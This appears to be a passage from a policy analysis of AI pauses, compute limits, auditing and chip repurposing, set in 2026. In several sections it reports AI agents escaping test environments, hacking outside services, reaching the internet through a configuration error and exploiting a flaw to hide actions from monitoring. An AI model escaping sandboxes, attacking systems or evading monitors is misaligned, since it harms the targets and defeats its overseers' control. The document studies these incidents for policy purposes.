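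A laboratory that had never paused would also have tripled its effective compute by then, so the pause turns six months of gradual growth into a single step without increasing the total. Freezing construction at the same time makes the step smaller and leaves the laboratory's effective compute a factor of 1.7 below where it would have been until it makes up the missing construction.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Estimates of yearly growth range from threefold to sixtyfold for algorithms, and from about 2.2-fold to fourfold for the leading laboratories' compute.

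| Yearly growth in algorithms | Yearly growth in compute | Jump after six months, building continues | Jump after six months, building frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 60-fold | 3-fold | 13-fold | 7.7-fold |

The rate at which algorithms improve matters most because its range is so wide. If they improved sixtyfold a year, a freeze on building would do little to prevent a large jump.

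A training pause might also slow progress on algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past improvement, the Transformer, helped large models far more than small ones, and researchers barred from training large models could miss the next such improvement. If the pause halved the growth of algorithms on a logarithmic scale, the jump in the threefold case would be 2.3 instead of 3, or 1.3 with building frozen. But laboratories could use the chips and staff freed by the pause to look for better algorithms. AI Impacts doubts that this would help much, since a laboratory that could easily make faster progress on algorithms would presumably already be doing so.

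### Time at the capability levels that matter

A pause might have little value even without an overhang. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that preparation is most useful in a "critical window" of capability, when models are not yet dangerous but are close enough for researchers to study the danger. The time the world spends in that window is what matters, and a short pause that ends before the window opens doesn't lengthen it.

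In this invented example, effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the threefold case above. The window lies between 27 and 243 times today's level, so crossing it normally takes a year. The table compares the effects of six-month pauses at different times.

| Start of the pause | Afterwards | Window opens | Window closes | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no pause | – | month 18 | month 30 | 12 months |
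| now | old rate resumes | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
| now | full catch-up by month 30 | about month 20 | month 30 | about 10 months |
| month 18 | old rate resumes | month 18 | month 36 | 18 months |
| month 18 | immediate catch-up | month 18 | month 30 | 12 months |

An immediate pause adds no time in the window if progress then resumes at its old rate. If laboratories catch up gradually, the pause shortens that time by two months, because they cross the window faster. The loss is smaller when the window is further off, because laboratories finish catching up before they reach it. A pause at the start of the window adds six months, but only if laboratories do not catch up afterwards. If they catch up at once, the world spends six months at the window's lower edge and then skips half of the window.

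felipecalerof concludes that governments should slow progress throughout the window, with limits they can tighten or loosen, and prefers caps and taxes on all research compute to a ban on large runs. The post still allows for a full pause in some circumstances, for instance if harm would appear suddenly with no warning signs, or if the necessary preparation would take so long that slowing down could not provide enough time.

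The argument is convincing about technical safety research, much of which needs models that don't exist yet. It is weaker for preparations that mainly need time. If progress resumes at its old rate after an early pause, legislators have six more months to pass a law before the window opens, and inspectors have as long to learn their work. felipecalerof also admits that nobody can tell where the window begins and that a government might not notice it had entered one, so a government that waits for the right moment to pause may miss it.

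### The case against a large overhang

AI Impacts doubts that AI development would fully catch up after a pause, mainly because progress leads to further progress. Better models speed up research, bring in revenue, lead investors to spend more, attract staff and produce useful data. A laboratory that stops improving its models loses some of each of these benefits, which would have produced part of the progress it then has to make up.

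This argument is strongest for broad, long restrictions. A laboratory that stops only its largest training runs can still sell its existing models, hire researchers and collect data from users. Most of the feedback therefore continues during a narrow pause, and development should catch up more afterwards than it would after a complete halt.

Long restrictions may also slow hardware progress. Chipmakers improve partly through experience and large production volumes, and felipecalerof expects several years of limits on research compute to reduce demand enough to slow this improvement. Six months would be too short. But the longer a ceiling lasts, the harder it is to enforce. Chips and algorithms still improve at least somewhat, so more companies and countries can afford to exceed the ceiling, and each would gain more by doing so. Keeping an overhang small permanently would mean restricting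 chip production or research itself, which felipecalerof considers very costly.

### What the laboratories stopped in 2026

Nobody has tried a six-month pause across the industry. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work.

| Company | Occasion | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | two weeks |
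| OpenAI | the same attack, and signs that its Astra model was a highly capable hacker | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August |
| Anthropic | summer 2026, after its models had hacked three organisations | higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | several weeks |
| OpenAI | a research model's access to the internet in September | training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
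| OpenAI | unauthorised behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra | the model's release | no end date announced |
| Anthropic | no incident | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks from November |

In every case the company could lift the restriction without anyone's permission. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration of its August delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

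#### OpenAI's summer stop

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

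The two-week pause, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said in its policy newsletter that it had chosen to slow some advanced runs, not to pause all research, training or products. The company said that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, so the safeguards took compute from other work.

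Astra, which was not involved in the attack, was a separate reason for caution. OpenAI's safety policy sets a "critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company said on 7 August that Astra might reach that level and later confirmed that it did. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the new security requirements were in place. OpenAI both wrote those requirements and judged that it had met them. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

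Construction plans went ahead. The newsletter that explained the pause also announced that OpenAI had joined a project to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in Pike County, Ohio. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved resources towards safety work, but OpenAI did not mention buying fewer chips or delaying a data centre in either of its two long statements on the stop.

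#### The September halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

The September stop was broader and shorter. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dated the decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again.

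OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on about 20 September, presumably because OpenAI stopped the affected run before the others. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before restarting.

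OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, published findings from an earlier pilot review. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs. A government that relied on this kind of pause would need fuller and earlier information.

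On 28 September, between the halt and the restart, OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. AI Impacts notes that a laboratory that only withholds a model still learns from training it, so a limit on deployment like this one slows the next model much less than a training pause would.

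#### Anthropic's stops

Anthropic at first took a different position from OpenAI. In mid-August it said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. The company had announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations.

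Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates the delay from November to January and says that no incident prompted it. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also gives January as the earliest start date. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

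UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued, and that Amodei concedes they will make up some of the lost time, but not all of it. His view falls between the two AI Impacts models, and he can see his company's research plans. Anthropic has also moved dozens of people to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. This could slow the next model more than the delay does, because it takes researchers away from work that normally continues during a training pause.

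The company has also barred staff from using a new frontier model to build its successors during the first 14 days after it is ready, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

Anthropic has kept the money and contracts it needs to expand. It raised about $81 billion in its stock-market listing on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. It must also pay for most of its planned compute whether or not it trains models.

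### How much a few weeks can change

At the growth rates used above, effective compute increases by about 7% in 11 days, 9% in two weeks and 29% in six weeks. None of these stops could have created a worrying overhang or delayed frontier AI by much, but they may have been long enough for their purpose, which was to repair particular weaknesses.

Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks "very substantial", in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He writes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. A company with so small a lead would expect to fall behind if it paused alone for six months, the length the 2023 signatories wanted.

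Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes between a company that uses up its lead in this way and one that drops out of the race. The company using up its lead has only as much time as that lead allows. One that drops out can take as long as it likes, but whoever remains in the race still poses the danger. He would also rather have standards that apply at every new level of capability, with a procedure for deciding when a developer may move on. He thinks it is a mistake to picture restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

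### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back that commitment. Semafor reported that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the change. A company is most likely to revise such a promise when keeping it has become expensive, which is also when the promise would matter. Yet Anthropic stopped some training later the same year, and OpenAI did so repeatedly. Both companies will evidently pause briefly when they see a reason to, with or without a standing pledge. Neither company's record is evidence that it would keep a long pause while competitors trained. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar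 la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

An example from Carlsmith helps to explain the February change. He imagines two rival countries that could each try to build superintelligence, and supposes that the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does and 10% if neither rushes. Building it first lowers the risk by ten percentage points if the rival is rushing anyway, but raises it by forty if the rival is holding back. Both sides can therefore do better by holding back, provided that each believes the other will too. The same reasoning applies to companies and gives laboratories a motive to ask for rules that bind all of them, but it fails if one side does not believe in the danger.

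Critics doubt that voluntary steps will get the industry that far. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei agrees that voluntary measures are not enough, since a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He still opposes a general halt, which he considers "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

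### The European Commission's power over models

The European Union already has a binding rule under which a model can be taken off the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Under Article 93 it can request that a provider comply with those duties or reduce a serious systemic risk found by an evaluation. It can also request that the provider restrict a model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can talk to the provider first and make any commitments the provider offers binding.

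Such a restriction would not depend on the company's willingness to continue it, unlike the laboratories' own stops. But it applies to the market, not to training. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It also generally excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission therefore could not have used Article 93 to order OpenAI's reinforcement-learning pauses or Anthropic's pretraining delay. It could have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra from European customers only after OpenAI had offered it to them.

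The Commission may know about a training run that it cannot stop, because a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations of training compute, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the Commission had a model withdrawn from the European market, the developer could still sell it elsewhere, and people would keep any openly available weights they had already downloaded. The power to withdraw a model can still influence training indirectly, since a model earns less if its developer cannot sell it in Europe. That would matter less to a laboratory that wants a model mainly to speed up its own research.

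Amodei's proposed American law would reach further than the EU can through its market power. It would require frontier companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds rather than compute caps. A company could cross a threshold only if its safety measures had improved to match. He has not proposed values for the thresholds. A few hours after his essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence may become.

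## Rules on how laboratories divide the compute they have

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop ways to "pace" AI research as AI systems take over more of it. They did not specify what pacing would involve. Several proposals would limit how much compute a laboratory may use for research, without restricting chips or data centres. Unlike a pause on final training runs, such rules would also limit experiments, data generation and the AI agents that do research inside the laboratory.

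### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, sets out a series of US rules. The first, a compute allocation floor of 100%, needs the least preparation. A company could use its chips only to run existing models for outside customers, and would have to leave any spare chips idle. All frontier training would stop. Some progress would continue, because staff could still find more efficient ways to run models, and a company that expected the order could generate training data in advance. The group sees this floor as a stopgap.

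A longer-lasting version would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust these shares accordingly. The group is confident that strict limits should begin by the time coding is fully automated, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about whether to start at once.

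The customer floor lets companies keep earning money during the restriction, but Anthropic would have to at least double the share of compute it gives to paying customers and free users. Together they accounted for at most about a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Demand might be high enough to fill the larger share, since felipecalerof notes that the industry is already short of compute. If demand were too low and the floor applied only to compute in use, a company could comply by switching chips off.

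A customer could also do a laboratory's research for it, for instance by using the laboratory's models to generate training data and then selling it the data. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of outside use of their models.

### Safety research and capabilities research

If companies must devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, they have an incentive to relabel ordinary research as safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell the difference, because companies know far more about their own work and most projects will combine the two. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

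The group proposes that, by default, a company publish the results and code of everything it runs on its safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, rather than judge what kind of research it was.

Complete openness could make the research less useful, since a laboratory would not want to test safety methods on its best production code if it then had to publish it. The group would allow exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. It would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the arrangement worked. Starting small is also more practical, since a 25% floor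 would have required Anthropic to spend about $2.2 billion on published safety research in the first half of 2026.

Publishing capabilities work removes a company's private advantage but does not undo the progress. Any advance would reach every competitor, including those in China, so the more capabilities work passed as safety research, the more it would help them catch up. The group also describes an alternative in which the research stays private, and auditors confirm that it is safety research and estimate how much it could improve the company's frontier models. This would require the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

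### How growth wears down a fixed share

When modelling its floors, the AI Futures Project assumed that safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so capabilities research would effectively keep 10% of compute.

Suppose a laboratory spent 60% of its compute on research before the rule. This share is plausible because it lies between OpenAI's in 2025 and Anthropic's in early 2026. Cutting that share to 10% reduces the laboratory's research compute sixfold on the first day. If its total compute triples every year, its research compute returns to the old level after ln 6 / ln 3, or about 1.6 years. If its total compute doubles every year, the recovery takes about 2.6 years.

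The laboratory would still have only a sixth of the research compute it would have had without the rule, so its lag behind its old path would stay at 1.6 or 2.6 years. To hold research compute at the reduced level while the compute stock tripled each year, the government would have to lower the research share from 10% to about 3.3% after one year and 1.1% after two. The alternative would be to limit growth in the stock itself, which is a capacity restriction.

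The simplified version of the AI Futures Model gives a rough idea of how this would affect software progress. In it, cutting experiment compute to one sixth roughly halves research effort. The table compares this cut with a freeze on compute growth, assuming that the stock of compute would otherwise grow about 2.3-fold a year.

| Progress in software, compared with its old rate | First day | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 12 years |
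|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stops growing | 100% | 76% | 55% | 34% |
| Research share falls from 60% to 10% | 49% | 61% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Both | 49% | 45% | 40% | 32% |

Unlike the freeze, the fixed share has its greatest effect on the first day and then weakens. The calculation leaves out the delay to larger training runs. It also treats research labour as human, although AI systems that do research also run on research compute. Once these systems do most of the research, a cut in compute would reduce labour as well as experiments, and progress would slow more than the table shows.

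The AI Futures Project's own modelling supports the same conclusion. Most of the time gained from a constant share comes at fairly low levels of capability. The group would rather gain time later, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can do more to help with safety.

### Caps and taxes on research compute

A limit on the amount of research compute, unlike a limit on research's share of a company's compute, does not loosen as the company buys more chips. felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on the research compute a company may use in a year, and a tax whose rate rises as the company approaches the cap. Small companies would pay no tax. A company that reached the cap could use additional chips only for purposes other than research. It could earn a higher cap by convincing regulators that it could manage faster progress safely, which would give it a commercial reason to invest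 in safety.

A separate cap on the size of single training runs would back up the limit on research compute. Final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, so without the cap a laboratory could put a year's allowance into one run about ten times as large as its usual final runs combined. A large run is also harder to disguise as serving customers than thousands of small experiments are.

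The choice between caps and taxes depends on how harm grows as AI becomes more capable. If harm rises suddenly beyond some level of capability, as it might with a model that escapes control, felipecalerof favours a cap that keeps companies below that level. If it rises gradually, as with changes that society needs time to adapt to, a tax fits better. A regulator who sets a cap knows how much research compute companies can use but not what the limit will cost them, and could cripple the industry by setting the cap too low. A regulator who sets a tax can predict the cost more easily than the amount of research.

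A tax also raises money and lets the most valuable research continue. As research becomes more profitable, companies are willing to pay more, so progress gradually speeds up again and less of an overhang builds up. But the tax slows research less each year unless the government raises the rate.

felipecalerof concedes that a tax works poorly if the companies willing to pay most also create the most risk. That seems likely at the frontier, where a laboratory that expects automated research to win it the market would probably just pay. The cap would therefore have to do most of the work against catastrophic risks. Tradable permits, which governments use for carbon emissions, have a similar problem. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a company emits it, but a given amount of computation is more dangerous in a frontier laboratory than in a startup.

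Companies could try to evade the cap by labelling research as inference or by splitting into several firms, each with its own allowance. A percentage floor encourages mergers instead, since a laboratory could merge with a business that has many customers and meet the floor without giving up any research. Company-level caps constrain only the leading companies, which lets those behind them catch up.

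Moving compute from research to customers can create other problems. felipecalerof would tax the deployment of the most capable models if AI began to cause mass unemployment, whereas the AI Futures floors would put more AI into use at once. A government worried about both research and jobs could not address both by moving chips between research and deployment.

### Older models for AI research

Instead of the floors, the AI Futures Project would consider a rule that a model may conduct or assist AI research only once nine months have passed since its training ended. Under this rule, companies could spend as much compute on research as they liked. Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days before using a new model to build its successors is a much weaker version of the same idea.

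The rule would be stricter the faster AI progresses. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 40% as long as the newest model can. If it doubles every three months, the old model can handle tasks one eighth as long. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself therefore have less reason to oppose the rule. In the group's modelling, the rule allows faster progress than the floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

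The rule would also delay the point when an AI system could sabotage research or shape the next model to serve its own goals. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it for research, which would give society more time to respond.

Readers of the AI Futures Project paper objected that it is hard to say when training ends, and that capabilities could build up without real-world evidence of whether the models were aligned. Auditors would also have to decide what counts as assisting AI research. An engineer would be allowed to use the newest model to fix billing software but not training software, even though the work might look much the same.

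The AI Futures Project regards all these rules as imperfect substitutes for a direct limit on risk. Under such a limit, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a maximum. As an illustration, the group suggests 1% a month for each of three companies, to bring the total risk down to around 40%. The group assumes the dangerous period would last 18 months if development ran at full speed, which gives a total of about 42%. If regulation stretched the period to two and a half years, the monthly limit would have to be nearer 0.6% to keep the total risk the same.

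Such estimates depend heavily on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A compute share that applies equally to every frontier company is harder to abuse.

### Limits that apply only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, does not think the automation of AI research justifies limits yet. Under its version of pacing, the government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, building applications, improving safety or making society more resilient.

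The think tank wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to prepare guidelines now. The guidelines would cover the thresholds, the division of resources between capabilities and safety research, and ways to keep companies commercially viable during the change. The think tank also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

The plan combines limits on use with more construction. The Institute for Progress calls the proposed ban on data centres potentially draconian because it would slow AI research and also prevent people from using new capacity for other problems. It recommends that Congress ensure companies can build data centres and get enough electricity for them, which assumes that a later restriction on use would work.

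A threshold could attract people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, since it would restrict nothing if progress turns out to be slow. The evidence on speed is mixed. According to the Institute for Progress, METR forecasts that AI will do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmark data showed no recent acceleration in capabilities.

The hardest decisions remain because nobody has set values for the thresholds, and crossing one would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. Anthropic made a similar commitment, to pause once models became too capable, but abandoned it, so a threshold probably needs legal force if it is still to apply when a company reaches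 it.

### Auditors inside the laboratories

Enforcing a compute share requires someone who can see what a company's chips are doing. The AI Futures Project would give outside or government auditors extensive internal access, although it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. The Institute for Progress also thinks domestic enforcement may require only the threat of legal action, without new technology.

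By the autumn of 2026, companies had begun to give outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company considers information about compute and training too commercially sensitive to publish, but promises evaluators deep access to its information. An auditor checking how a laboratory divides its compute would need that kind of access.

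OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Their initial work concerns alignment and safeguards, not how OpenAI divides its compute, according to the announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Critics told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have no access to the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These limits would be serious in a compute audit, because a company that had mislabelled its research could steer auditors away from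 the people who knew.

Some of the terms protect the evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and is allowed to explain the limits of its work publicly. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

Auditors are also short of time and staff. Three researchers investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face but spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident. Checking compute shares might be easier than reconstructing an incident, since companies already track their compute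 closely. But auditors would have to keep checking every frontier company for as long as the rule lasted.

The evaluators' independence is another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and that the two companies have had a business partnership since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

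All this access is voluntary. One reader of the AI Futures paper pointed out that a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then restrict access once an audit would constrain its training. Another noted that bank examiners have a legal right to enter. Anthropic's draft federal bill would go some way towards giving AI auditors similar legal backing by requiring registered outside evaluators to review large developers regularly, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could block a model only if it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and only with a judge's approval. The bill could therefore secure the auditors' position without giving them a compute limit to enforce.

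### Legal authority and the American lead

The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could impose a simple version of these rules immediately. One reader disagreed, arguing that no federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation and that the Defense Production Act, the most relevant emergency power, exists to make factories produce more. The reader estimated that a new law, a new agency and a final rule would take four to six years. Coding would be fully automated by then, according to most of the project's own forecasts.

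Others replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that the executive has already pressed AI companies without clear legal authority. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Informal pressure can evidently stop a product for a few weeks, but it is much less suited to enforcing a required percentage of compute for years against companies that can sue. A rule on how compute is used is therefore quick to apply only once the legal power and the auditors exist, and creating those can take longer than building a data centre.

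President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI as coming from "negative forces", so even if a later administration adopted a rule, its successor might repeal it. In the example above, repeal would let the laboratory increase its research compute sixfold overnight. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting a safety floor of 5–20% now, to set a precedent and give auditors experience. felipecalerof mentions the opposite worry, that a government with the power to slow AI will use it even when it is the wrong tool.

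If only the United States adopted such a rule, competition from China would limit how long it could last. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, because Chinese companies depend heavily on American models and algorithms. Closing that lead in a year implies that China alone would advance at a third to two thirds of the American pace. If so, a rule that slowed American research without stopping it could last more than a year before China caught up, although Chinese companies would keep learning from whatever the Americans released.

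The American lead may therefore run out before growth in compute undoes a sixfold cut. Growth would matter much more in a longer international agreement, such as the group's Plan A, because a fixed share would lose most of its effect on the rate of software progress within a few years.

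## Whether compute can be repurposed

A compute allocation floor makes a laboratory move chips from research to serving customers. If the laboratory can reassign chips easily, it can also move them back when the rule ends. A construction ban has a similar weakness if companies can turn other buildings into AI data centres or use phone-chip factories to make AI chips. The size of this problem varies across the supply chain, because a laboratory can reassign a chip in seconds, while a memory maker may need years to convert its production lines.

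### Chips that train and serve

Most AI chips can be used both to train models and to run them, though the two jobs make different demands. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a preprint that argues for running models on smaller devices closer to users, points out that companies answer customers' questions on the same Nvidia H100 and AMD MI300X chips that they buy for training.

| | Training | Inference |
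|---|---|---|
| Memory | about 16 bytes per parameter with a common method | 1–2 bytes per parameter, plus a cache for each conversation |
| Links between chips | terabytes per second across thousands of chips | few or none beyond one chip, for models up to about 70 billion parameters |
| Location | very large sites | many sites, preferably near users |

A model is made up of numbers called parameters. Training it takes more memory than running it because the chips must also store information on how to adjust each parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Running the same model takes 70–140 gigabytes, and one H200 can just hold the larger amount.

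A chip bought for training can serve customers without changes, and one bought for serving can also train models, though it may be installed somewhere unsuited to training. According to *ROSE* (2026), a paper on sharing chips between the two jobs, many AI organisations keep their serving chips in separate data centres. The links to those sites carry at most 25 gigabytes per second, a small fraction of what large training runs need.

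The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek repurposes some of its chips every day. By its own account, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, all the machines in its serving system handle customer requests during the busy daytime hours. The company moves some of them to research and training at night, when demand drops.

Switching chips from serving customers to other work takes little effort, since the chips stay in their racks and only the software changes. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that lends groups of serving chips to reinforcement learning or to jobs that can wait, and restarts a model in seconds. The system in *ROSE* avoids the restart by keeping both the customers' model and the other job's model in memory, and it gives customers priority. However, a second large model takes up memory that the chips need for customers' conversations.

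### Chips built for inference

Some chips can run models but are poor at training them. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use from 2015, was for inference only, and its 8-bit arithmetic was too coarse for the small adjustments that training makes. The chip company Groq stored models in memory on the chip itself, which is very fast but holds only 230 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fills about 300 of these chips. Training it by the common method would take nearly 5,000 just to hold the parameters and the other values that training stores.

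Other designs are less specialised. Huawei recommends its Ascend 950DT for both training and generating text. It recommends the 950PR, which has slower memory, for processing users' prompts and for recommendation systems.

A government that wanted to limit training but not services could exempt inference-only chips from its restrictions. These chips would be fairly hard to convert to ordinary training, since no software update can add memory or faster links. Developers could still use them for research, because a growing part of research consists of running models.

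### Bitcoin mines and ordinary data centres

Bitcoin mines already have large connections to the power grid, which new data centres often wait years for. In June 2024 Core Scientific, an American mining company, agreed to convert about 200 megawatts of its sites for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. It planned to start work in the second half of that year and have the sites running in the first half of 2025. The announced capital spending was about $300 million, or $1.5 million per megawatt. Pilz and Heim's estimate for new infrastructure is equivalent to $5–10 million per megawatt, so either the conversion was very cheap or the announced sum covered only part of the work.

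Converting a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data centre mainly reuses the land, the substation and the power contract. The mining machines are useless for AI because they can do only one kind of calculation. They also tolerate heat and power cuts, so miners often keep them in simple sheds that would not suit AI chips.

Converted bitcoin mines could replace a noticeable but limited part of the capacity that a construction ban blocked. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that bitcoin mining used 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of almost 16 gigawatts. Anthropic has estimated that the United States alone will need at least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028. Converting every bitcoin mine in the world would free up just under a third of that.

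Ordinary data centres need new cooling, and often new electrical equipment, to run AI. AI can require more than 100 kilowatts per rack, which is too much for air cooling, according to *Retrofit and Modernization Strategies*, guidance from ASHRAE, an engineering society for heating and cooling. AI chips also draw power in synchronised bursts that can trip older circuit breakers.

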